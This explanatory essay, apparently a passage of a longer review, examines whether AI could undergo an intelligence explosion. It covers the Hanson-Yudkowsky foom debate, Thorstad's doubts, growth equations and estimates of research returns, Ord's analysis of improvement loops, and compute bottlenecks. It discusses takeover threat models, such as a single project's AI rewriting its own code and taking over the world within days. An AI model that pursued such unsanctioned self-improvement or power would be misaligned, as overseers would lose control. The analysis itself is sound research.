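Bostrom has other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers who had copied one human brain into software could soon simplify the copy or copy more brains. An AI could absorb the Library of Congress, or run on better hardware. A single clever insight might be all that is missing, or a system's general reasoning might become good enough to apply to its own design. Thorstad finds the improvements to brain copies, data and hardware plausible, but sees no reason to think they would be large and sustained enough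 to produce an intelligence explosion. He regards the last two reasons as restatements of the hope that an explosion will happen.

### One project or the whole economy?

Neither Chalmers's argument nor Bostrom's equation settles whether the explosion would happen in one AI system or across many. The variable *I* in the equation could describe one program in one laboratory or all the AI in the world. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, in late 2008. They debated it again in person in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, an e-book of the exchange that Yudkowsky's institute published in 2013. "Foom" is their word for a sudden takeoff.

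In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson sums up the view he opposes as the claim that a cheap, unnoticed machine in a basement, able to change its own mental architecture, could become powerful enough to take over the world in perhaps a weekend. Yudkowsky himself is less definite about timing, and allows in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that the climb to superintelligence could take years or seconds. He is more confident that the returns would be large and that one project would probably get most of them.

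Yudkowsky illustrates returns with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of k new neutrons. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down. The growth was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons came out late. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Self-improvement likewise has a return, k, and a delay before that return arrives. Yudkowsky calls the outcome a fizzle if k is below 1, combustion if it is slightly above 1, and an explosion if it is well above 1 and the delays are short.

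Part of his case for high returns is that evolution shows no sign of having run into steeply diminishing ones. Successive improvements in our ancestors' brains did not each take ten times as long as the last. Evolution is also a very inefficient design process. A gene that gives a 3% advantage takes 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million, while an engineer doesn't have to wait nearly that long to make a change.

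He also argues that human history is a poor guide to the speed of the loop. People have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computing in almost everything except their own brains, which they could not enlarge, speed up or rewire. An AI could do all three. It would also have a strong reason to prefer quick gains. An investment that returns 0.1% an hour, reinvested, grows more than six-thousandfold in a year, far more than one that returns a hundredfold in the same time. Such an AI would therefore work on its own code long before it considered building a chip factory.

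Hanson accepts that growth could speed up enormously. He has predicted that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in somewhere between a month and a year, and in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* he describes history as a series of abrupt jumps to faster growth. But he expects the gains to come from everywhere at once. A tractor has thousands of parts, and even a huge improvement to one of them usually makes the tractor only slightly better. The rest of the world is already trying as hard as it can to innovate, so he sees little reason to expect one small project to do it much faster. If better software makes it easier to write better software, the project's rivals benefit too. A project that kept its discoveries to itself could stop rivals from copying them, but it would give up revenue it needs to grow. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser quotes,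 Hanson says a local explosion requires one small team to become better at innovation or theft than everyone else in the world put together.

Yudkowsky and Hanson's most useful disagreement is about whether improvements spread from one AI project to another. In 2013 China's economy was growing faster than Australia's, which Yudkowsky explained by saying that China could easily import knowledge others had already produced. Our ancestors kept pulling further ahead of chimpanzees because genes for better brains did not cross between species. Lagging AI projects would catch up if they could borrow improvements as countries do, but if they are more like species, a lead of seven days might become permanent. Yudkowsky thought the comparison with species was closer, because AI designs were then so varied that one project could hardly use another's improvements. Hanson thought that successful methods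 would replace most of the others. Yudkowsky admitted that this argument, together with the faster progress of chess programs once their authors shared code, had moved him some way towards Hanson's view.

Events since then have mostly favoured Hanson on this point. The leading AI companies now build the same general kind of system. Genewein and colleagues cite candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how hard certain problems are for computers, from both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. We would not expect this if one project were leaving the others behind. The idea of a small project in a basement also looks wrong, since training a leading model takes more money and chips than such a project would have. But there are only a few leading projects, they keep many of their methods secret, and a local explosion could still begin inside a large company.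 If returns were high enough, even a short lead would matter.

The global takeoff Hanson expects might not be reassuring either. The AI systems would trade improvements with one another, but human brains, as Yudkowsky notes, have no way to install them. People could be left behind even if the gains spread across thousands of firms.

The debate was less conclusive about the size of the returns. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's economic model included only copies of human minds, never smarter ones, and so was bound to underestimate growth. Hanson answered that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean thinking it negligible. He had data about human minds but none about smarter ones, which was why Yudkowsky thought extrapolating from past growth would mislead. No experiment available in 2008 could have shown who was right.

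### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad challenges the growth assumptions directly. He gives five reasons to doubt a strong version of the hypothesis, in which AI's general intelligence accelerates until it is orders of magnitude above the human level.

He first argues that sustained hyperbolic growth is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Accelerating trends have misled people before. In 1960, a well-known model of hyperbolic growth, fitted to the history of world population, predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026. It is now a little over eight billion, and United Nations projections from 2019 have it levelling off at around eleven billion by 2100.

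Good ideas also get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The best-known figure comes from a study of Moore's law by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. From 1971 to 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold, so the industry needed about eighteen times as much research effort to keep the number of transistors on a chip doubling at its usual pace.

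Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can run infinitely fast and the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. His fourth is physical limits. The transistors on the best chips are already only about ten atoms across, and chips overheat if they draw too much power.

Finally, intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources that go into it. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power had produced only linear improvement in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million. Few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent, and anyone who did would need to explain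 what that number means.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. The demand for extraordinary evidence affects how much evidence we should ask for, but it isn't evidence about AI. Bottlenecks and physical limits guarantee that growth stops somewhere, but growth that stopped at a thousand times the human level would still count as an explosion. The two reasons an explosion might never start are the falling productivity of research and the slow growth of intelligence, and these depend on each other.

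Bostrom inferred falling recalcitrance from Moore's law by assuming constant effort. Since semiconductor research effort in fact rose eighteenfold, Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising. But the eighteenfold rise is in the effort per doubling, and recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation is the effort per unit. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million, so the effort behind each additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 150,000. If a unit of intelligence is like a transistor, recalcitrance fell almost as steeply as Bostrom assumed, and intelligence in his equation still reaches infinity in finite time.

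If a unit of intelligence is more like a doubling, as the chess results suggest, then recalcitrance did rise, and growth is slower than exponential. So Thorstad's conclusion depends on his fifth reason as well as his second, and also on the choice of scale, as with the chess ratings.

### When AI supplies the labour

Growth economists avoid this problem by counting research effort instead of intelligence. In their standard models, research produces new ideas, and each idea makes the next one harder to find, as Thorstad says. As long as the researchers are people, their number grows slowly, and the increasing difficulty of finding ideas limits growth. But if AI can do most of the work and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers, better technology leads to more researchers, who improve the technology further. The models then allow hyperbolic growth even though ideas keep getting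 harder to find.

The semiconductor figures show how this can happen. An eighteenfold rise in effort over about 21 doublings means that each doubling took roughly 14% more effort than the one before. In the speed explosion that Solomonoff described, the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, because the researchers think twice as fast, so the series adds up to four years. If each doubling also needs 14% more work, the second takes about 1.14 years instead of one, the third takes about 0.65 years instead of half a year, and the series adds up to about 4.7 years. The eighteenfold fall in research productivity, the most striking number in the case against an explosion, therefore delays the point at which speed becomes infinite by only about eight months.

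This shows that diminishing returns are not enough to rule out an explosion. An explosion depends on whether each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one uses up. This is not a forecast, though. It assumes that chip research needs only thinking, when it also needs factories, equipment and experiments, which don't speed up just because the researchers do. It also assumes that a chip twice as good makes a researcher twice as productive, which Thorstad's fifth reason casts doubt on.

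Thorstad leaves some room for this. He writes that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten progress that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He objects to claims of improvement by many orders of magnitude, and distinguishes these from weaker economic claims, which he considers highly contentious but worth taking seriously. Another philosophical paper, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the opposing side. It concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change what AI can do, within a short time, by enough to matter for safety.

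That verdict on the philosophical case seems about right. Chalmers and Bostrom show what would have to be true for an explosion to happen, but give little evidence that it is true. Thorstad's doubts apply most strongly to sustained growth, and much less to a burst that compresses several years of progress into one. Such a burst might be enough to reach superintelligence from a starting point close to it.

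### Four routes to superintelligence

An intelligence explosion is also only one of the possible routes to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI, and three of them don't require recursive self-improvement.

One route to superintelligence is to keep scaling up compute, data and models. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Multiplied together and rounded down, these make effective compute grow about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would increase it by a factor of ten billion, enough to run more AIs than there are people alive for every one that runs today. If each were at human level and ran much faster than a person, it would be hard to deny that they were collectively superintelligent. But money, energy, chips and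 data may not keep up for that long. One estimate is that high-quality text will run out later this decade.

Another route is a new method. According to the paper, most researchers think today's approach is not enough even for AGI without additions such as continual learning. A more radical change might greatly reduce the data or energy needed, and people could discover such a method without help from AI. This route is also the hardest to forecast, because anyone who could describe the breakthrough in detail would be close to making it.

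Superintelligence might also come from many AGIs working together, which Bostrom calls collective superintelligence. They might organise themselves through markets or under central direction. They would have some advantages over human organisations. For example, an AGI chief executive could more or less literally talk to every employee, and so would need fewer layers of management. Nobody yet knows how much a group of near-identical copies would gain from working together, because human groups owe much of their success to the differences between their members.

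The remaining route is recursive self-improvement, which Genewein and colleagues take to include more than a program rewriting itself. AI can improve the code and chip designs of its successors, which they compare to genetic evolution. It can also produce proofs, tools and training data for later systems to learn from, as human culture does. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go this way, by learning from its own games while its design stayed fixed. AIs can also specialise, which frees resources for more AIs and further specialisation. Weak versions of this feedback loop are arguably already running. It might still stall if AI produces new ideas faster than anyone can check whether they are improvements. Forecasters have no historical precedent to fit a model to, and Genewein and colleagues leave open everything from hyperbolic growth to an early plateau.

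The four routes can run in parallel and speed one another up. For example, a company that reached AGI by scaling alone could put thousands of copies to work on AI research the same day, providing the researchers needed for the self-improvement loop.

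## How fast could an intelligence explosion go?

Putting thousands of AIs to work on AI research would speed it up, but that alone would not make an explosion. For that, each improvement has to make the next one come sooner. Most attempts to work out whether this would happen start from one short equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

- A measures how good the AI is. It could stand for capability, but most recent models use algorithmic efficiency.
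- dA/dt is the rate at which A rises.
- k is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- p is the growth exponent, which determines how strongly past progress speeds up further progress.

If p is 0, A drops out of the right-hand side and grows linearly. If p is ½, A grows roughly with the square of time. If p is 1, A grows exponentially, doubling every ln 2 / k units of time for as long as the equation holds. If p is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

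This follows from comparing one doubling of A with the next. In the later doubling, A starts twice as high, so it has twice as far to rise, but it rises 2^p times as fast at each corresponding point. The later doubling therefore takes 2/2^p, or 2^(1−p), times as long. If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows in percentage terms. If p is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by the same proportion, and infinitely many fit into a finite period. Bostrom's equation becomes the case p = 2 once the machine supplies most of the design effort.

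Ord uses the term "singular growth" for growth that would reach infinity in finite time, and isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real AI to do so. The equation must stop describing the AI by the date at which it reaches infinity, but it can still be a good model before then, just as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish very well until they run short of food.

### Adding the researchers

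The basic equation gives no reason for p to have one value rather than another. Most recent work gets one from the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 described research across a whole economy like this:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

- A is now the level of technology.
- L is the number of researchers.
- δ (delta) is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda) measures how well research divides among more people. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make it only 52% faster, because they duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating.
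- β (beta) measures how much harder ideas get to find. If β is 0.4, then each time the technology doubles, the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve falls by 24%.

If the number of researchers never changes, L^λ is constant and p is 1 − β, so any positive β makes growth slower than exponential. Yet technology has grown exponentially for long periods, which Jones attributed to exponential growth in the number of researchers.

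Better AI software could supply researchers much faster than population growth does. Imagine that AI does all the research, and let A be the amount of research work that each unit of compute yields. Then

L = CA

where C is the compute that the laboratory devotes to running its AI researchers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

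dA/dt = δ(CA)^λA^(1−β) = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

With a fixed stock of chips, δC^λ is just another constant, like k in the first equation. So

p = 1 + λ − β

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra researchers from each improvement more than make up for the ideas it uses up.

Two examples show how much the pace of growth depends on β. In both, λ is 0.6 and efficiency initially takes six months to double. With β at 0.4, p is 1.2 and each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. With β at 0.75, p is 0.85 and each doubling takes 11% longer. The middle column of the table shows steady exponential growth for comparison.

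| | β = 0.75 (p = 0.85) | β = 0.6 (p = 1) | β = 0.4 (p = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Fifth doubling | 9.1 months | 6 months | 3.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 15.3 months | 6 months | 1.7 months |
| Total time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 100 months | 60 months | 35 months |
| Infinity | never | never | after about 46 months |

The cases are hard to tell apart early on, because the first two doublings take about 11 months in the fastest case and just under 13 in the slowest. Even in the slowest case, efficiency rises about sixtyfold in the 46 months that the fastest case takes to reach infinity.

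### What r means

The letter r has two meanings in this literature. Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is p here, while most other writers use it for the ratio λ/β, the returns to research effort. Since β is positive, both quantities pass 1 when λ equals β, so r > 1 implies acceleration under either definition. But their values differ: in the examples above, the accelerating case has a p of 1.2 and a ratio of 1.5, and the slowing case has a p of 0.85 and a ratio of 0.8. From here on, r means the ratio.

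The ratio is popular because researchers can estimate it from history without knowing λ and β separately. In a field where both the number of researchers and the technology have been growing steadily, each doubling of researchers raises L^λ by a factor of 2^λ. For growth to stay steady, the increasing difficulty of finding ideas must cancel this exactly, which happens once A has doubled λ/β times. So r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input, and dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input gives an estimate of it. The semiconductor figures that Thorstad cites, about 21 doublings of transistor numbers for an eighteenfold rise in effort, give an r of about 5, although that effort includes spending on equipment as well as people.

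Once AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research workforce. The process speeds up if that doubled workforce brings more than one further doubling of efficiency (r above 1) and slows if it brings less than one (r below 1).

How quickly the acceleration happens depends on β as well as r, because p − 1 = β(r − 1). In the earlier accelerating example, r was 1.5. Raising λ to 1.5 and β to 1 leaves r unchanged, but the model then reaches infinity after about 20 months instead of 46.

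### Estimates of r

The most widely used estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI. They measured output using existing estimates of how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen. They measured input by counting the papers published in each field, as a stand-in for the number of researchers. Their central estimates for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning are between 1.2 and 1.9.

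The uncertainty is large. For language models, the central estimate is 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision, it is 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning include both values that would lead to an explosion and values at which progress would fizzle out.

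Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data are weak. A count of language papers misses work from other fields that language models depend on, such as the "residual connections" that computer vision researchers helped to develop. For output, they had only an average growth rate, so they had to assume that progress was steady. Under one standard assumption about how much experiments depend on compute, their central estimates would all drop below 1.

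In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) turned these estimates into a timetable. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Pachocki. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's figures across the three fields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling takes 2^(−0.39), or about 76%, as long as the last. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, an estimate of how long software improvements alone now take to double training efficiency. Progress becomes ten times faster after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings, which take about 17 months in total.

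So if AI took over all AI research, r stayed at its current value and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. In the same model, progress becomes infinitely fast only about two months later, which suggests that the equation is by then already close to the point where it must fail.

The 17-month estimate also depends on an odd value of λ. In Jones's model λ is at most 1, because researchers get in one another's way. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than two and a half times as fast, so each researcher would have to become more productive as others joined. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic, attribute them to poor data, and hope that r is more reliable than its two parts. With the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and about three years if λ is 0.6.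 These are still short times, but the 17-month estimate is much less reliable than the estimate of r it is based on.

Chan and colleagues list reasons why estimates of r could be too high or too low. The compute available to researchers grew rapidly over the same years, and some inventions, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, pay off mainly at large scale. Some of the progress attributed to research may therefore have come from the added compute, which would make the true r lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make it higher. The existing figures also measure how efficiently models can be trained, while the number of AI researchers a laboratory can employ depends on how efficiently models can be run, and nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for both.

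Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tries to fix this last problem. The main evidence is the fall in the compute needed to run a model that gets a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Combined with three estimates from training, it suggests that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Comparing the two on a logarithmic scale gives an r of 1.07, so each doubling of research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to keep up the pace.

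The plausible range for r is again wide, from 0.45 to 2.52. In Tadepalli's simulations of this uncertainty, r exceeded 1 in 56% of cases. An explosion occurred in only 49%, because in the model it also requires AI to take over the remaining research tasks quickly enough. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as a probability, since it reflects ranges chosen to span the published evidence. An earlier estimate of r by Ege Erdil and colleagues, based on the history of chess programs, was lower still, at 0.83. Existing estimates of the growth in efficiency differ by a factor of ten, and knowing the true figure would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model.

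An r of 1.07 would technically produce an intelligence explosion, but hardly anybody would recognize it as one. With β at 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, as in the calculation by Chan and colleagues, progress would take about seven years to become ten times faster. Efficiency would have to double 47 times in that period, a rise of more than a hundred trillionfold, and it would probably hit some limit long before then. Over the next few years, progress with an r of 1.07 would look much more like progress with an r of 0.95 than with an r of 1.9, so whether r is above 1 gets more attention than it deserves.

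### Before full automation

The timetable Chan and colleagues calculated begins when AI can do all of AI research, whereas in Tadepalli's model people always do some of it, though their share keeps shrinking. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the feedback loop could sustain itself while people still do part of the work. In this loop, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research effort, which produces more efficient algorithms. Progress accelerates if each gain in efficiency leads to a larger one.

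Their rough calculation measures capability in points on Epoch AI's index. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so a given percentage increase in effort yields about the same percentage increase in efficiency. Gaining one point takes about 15% more efficiency. For progress to sustain itself, a one-point improvement in the AI must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15%.

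The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive, after the company's models had gained 16 points. That works out at 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. But they also think the return per point is rising, so the loop could still become self-sustaining soon.

In most of these models, AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer, although Good thought growth in intelligence was essential. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and considers it something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on its own intelligence. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would arguably have little impact on the world. Accounting for intelligence could raise r, because a cleverer researcher may be worth far more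 than two ordinary ones, or lower it, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency.

### Improvement comes in steps

Differential equations model feedback as instantaneous, with every small gain in efficiency going straight back into research and producing further gains. Real improvement loops take time, because someone has to design, train and deploy a better system before it can contribute. In August 2026, Ord showed that this delay changes the mathematics more than one might expect. He calls the time each loop takes the "generation time".

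Take the case p = 2, with a loop of three months. In the continuous equation, let A start at 2 and rise at a rate of A² per loop. It reaches infinity after half a loop, about six weeks, before the first successor even exists. Now let the gain arrive only at the end of each loop:

A_(n+1) = A_n + A_n²

A goes from 2 to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and after a year it is about 3.3 million. This growth is extremely fast, but A is still finite at any given date, because only finitely many loops finish by then and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if the loops get shorter, as long as they never drop below some minimum length, even one second.

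Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the duration of each improvement loop shrinks towards zero. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) describes a speed explosion in which computer speed doubles in two years, then in one year, then in half a year and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Ord generalised this into a theorem. Let T_n be the time that the nth loop takes, and ΔA_n the amount by which it raises A. Then A reaches infinity in finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

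1. The times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
2. The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity.

Ord calls the condition on the times the "Zeno condition", after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how a runner can complete infinitely many steps.

The proof is short. If the times have no finite total, only finitely many loops finish before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A never rises above a certain level, however many loops there are. If the times have a finite total and the gains don't, infinitely many loops finish by a definite date, and A passes every finite level before then.

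Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Suppose the first loop takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. These times shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total grows without limit, so A would never reach infinity even if each loop multiplied it by 2^A. If the nth loop instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is slightly faster, A reaches infinity after about a century, even if each loop adds only 1/n to it. Moravec found a similar threshold for Solomonoff's model, which reaches infinity in a finite time if the nth generation of computers is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

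Singular growth therefore depends mostly on shortening the loop, and hardly at all on how much each loop achieves. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of recursive self-improvement, makes the related point that larger gains in one generation do not necessarily shorten the next. Doubling time, the usual measure of progress, does not distinguish between the two effects. It falls if the loops get shorter, but also if they stay the same length and each achieves more, and only shortening the loops could lead to infinite growth in a finite time.

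This leaves a large class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Suppose an AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, the first twelve months would multiply A by 1.1 × 1.2 × … × 2.2, or about 310, and A would still be finite on every later date, even though the economists' equation would suggest that it was heading for infinity. Such growth is rare in continuous models. It occurs if dA/dt equals A × log A, for example, but not if it equals A to any power greater than 1. When improvement comes in steps, such growth is the normal result of increasing returns.

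The steps also affect how far the 17-month estimate can be trusted. If λ and β stay the same but the AI researchers receive their upgrades only every three months, efficiency rises about fivefold after a year, compared with thirteenfold under the continuous equation. After 18 months it has risen about eighteenfold, compared with well over a thousandfold. The delay therefore makes a big difference well before the continuous equation reaches infinity. Real laboratories would fall somewhere in between, since they can install some improvements immediately while others have to wait for a new model.

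### From human speed to a plateau

Ord notes that how short the improvement loop could become depends on what is being improved. A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades to develop, while a better pretraining method takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But the fastest loops change only a small part of the system. An AI that kept rewriting its scaffold without changing the model inside would probably soon run out of improvements. Ord thinks it very unlikely that a loop covering everything that matters could take almost no time.

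Suppose that in Solomonoff's example each new generation of computers also takes three months to manufacture, however fast the researchers think. The doublings then take 27, 15, 9, 6 and 4.5 months, approaching three months but never going below it. Growth accelerates for several years and then becomes exponential again, but much steeper, with speed rising nearly sixteenfold a year.

Ord thinks a real explosion might follow the same course, which he divides into phases. At first people do all the research and AI improves exponentially at human speed. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time shrinks and progress approaches machine speed. Growth is then faster than exponential, and the equations for singular growth may fit it quite well. When the generation time can fall no further, progress continues at a high but constant percentage rate, provided each loop still improves the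 AI by the same factor. Finally the AI approaches some ceiling and the curve flattens.

The simplest equation for the last two phases is the logistic:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is the height of the ceiling. While A is much smaller than K, the second term is negligible and growth is exponential. As A approaches K, the two terms cancel and growth stops. The equation doesn't determine K. An explosion might end well below the limits of intelligence itself, though people often assume it would reach them. The best possible neural network might be far below those limits, and the AI might lack the data to learn certain skills at all. Two explosions that started from different systems could therefore end at different levels.

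People living through the change would find it hard to tell which phase had begun, because whether growth is singular depends on the whole curve. A measured r above 1 over some period is evidence of an approaching explosion but can't confirm one, and an r below 1 can't rule one out. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. He also warns that the difficulty of reaching infinity shouldn't reassure us. If automation made research ten times faster and the pace never increased again, the curve would keep its ordinary shape, but every year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

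## Would compute, slow experiments or costs stop it?

Most of the equations so far treat research as pure thinking, so in them more AI researchers always bring more progress. But an AI company also needs chips to run experiments, data to train models and time for training to finish, and AI may not be able to do all of the research. If any of these limits holds up the work, a thousandfold increase in AI researchers might achieve very little.

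### Chips for experiments

The number of researchers could rise a thousandfold. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. Models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours, which implies a workforce of 20 million. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models. Even at the low end, one company could run the equivalent of 2 million top researchers, while the leading companies now employ thousands. But the chips these researchers would need to test their ideas would not multiply in the same way.

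Whether this matters depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a lack of experiments. Researchers might choose their experiments more carefully, or design smaller ones that answer the same question. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which appears in a standard formula for the amount of effective research, F:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

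- K is the compute available for experiments.
- L is research labour, both human and AI.
- γ (gamma) is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1.
- σ measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. At 0 they can't do so at all. At 1 the formula turns into K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose that compute and labour have equal weight, and that a laboratory starts with one unit of each. It then gets far more labour but no more chips. Its effective research rises by these factors:

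| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| ½ | 1.98 | just under 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

If σ is ½, the first figure is 1 / (½ + ½ × 1/100), or 1.98. Even infinite labour would only double the amount of research.

The dividing line is therefore σ = 1. Above it, chips never impose a ceiling, and an explosion still requires λ to exceed β. At 1, labour counts only in proportion to its weight. If that weight is one half, the returns to research effort, r, must exceed 2, which is more than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. Below 1, an explosion requires new ideas to get easier to find as research goes on. If they did, human researchers could have set one off without AI.

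Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute and labour replace each other easily, the companies should have responded by buying much more compute per employee, and the size of that response gives σ. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that compute is not a bottleneck.

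This estimate treats a given amount of compute as equally useful whatever the size of the leading models. But experiments may have to grow with those models to show what works at their scale. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation using the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its models. They got a σ of −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

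Both results come from the same historical data. Compute got cheaper and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as one would expect if it was replacing labour. But each frontier experiment got more expensive, and companies spent a growing share on experiments too, as one would expect if they couldn't do without them. So the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow with the frontier, which we can't tell from the data.

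The data are also thin, with only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments the same in every year, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The ratio is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%.

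Even if σ is close to zero, AI with better judgement could learn more from the same amount of compute. Researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones. If AI learned to get the same information from experiments a tenth of the size, the same chips could run ten times as many, and the maximum rate of research would rise tenfold. The AI would have to keep getting better at this for progress to keep accelerating, but even a single tenfold rise would be large. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help in the same way, because they reduce the compute needed for an experiment and for a frontier model by the same proportion.

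A fixed stock of chips might also limit which discoveries are worth making. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose estimates Tadepalli uses, retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a gain in efficiency of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. The rest came from changes that pay off more as models get larger. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which

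capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute and "min" means the smaller of the two. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 until the company gets more chips.

A more hopeful reading of the same history is that researchers who expected more compute every year had little reason to look for methods that work without it. If the supply stopped growing, they would start looking, though nobody knows how much they would find.

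### Tasks that resist automation

If AI can't do some of the work, the people who do it will set the pace. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks "weak links". In their model of the economy every task is essential, so an infinite supply of all but one still leaves total output finite. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Better machines for the same jobs would have achieved little, and most of the growth came from giving machines new jobs. (To find out which tasks businesses had automated and when, they asked ChatGPT, which they themselves call a "heroic" measurement.)

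They then project the model forward. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite in the model, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

These dates are for the whole economy, which includes building houses and looking after the sick. AI research may be much easier to automate, since it takes place almost entirely on computers and often has clear measures of success. The companies that want to automate it also know it better than any other kind of work.

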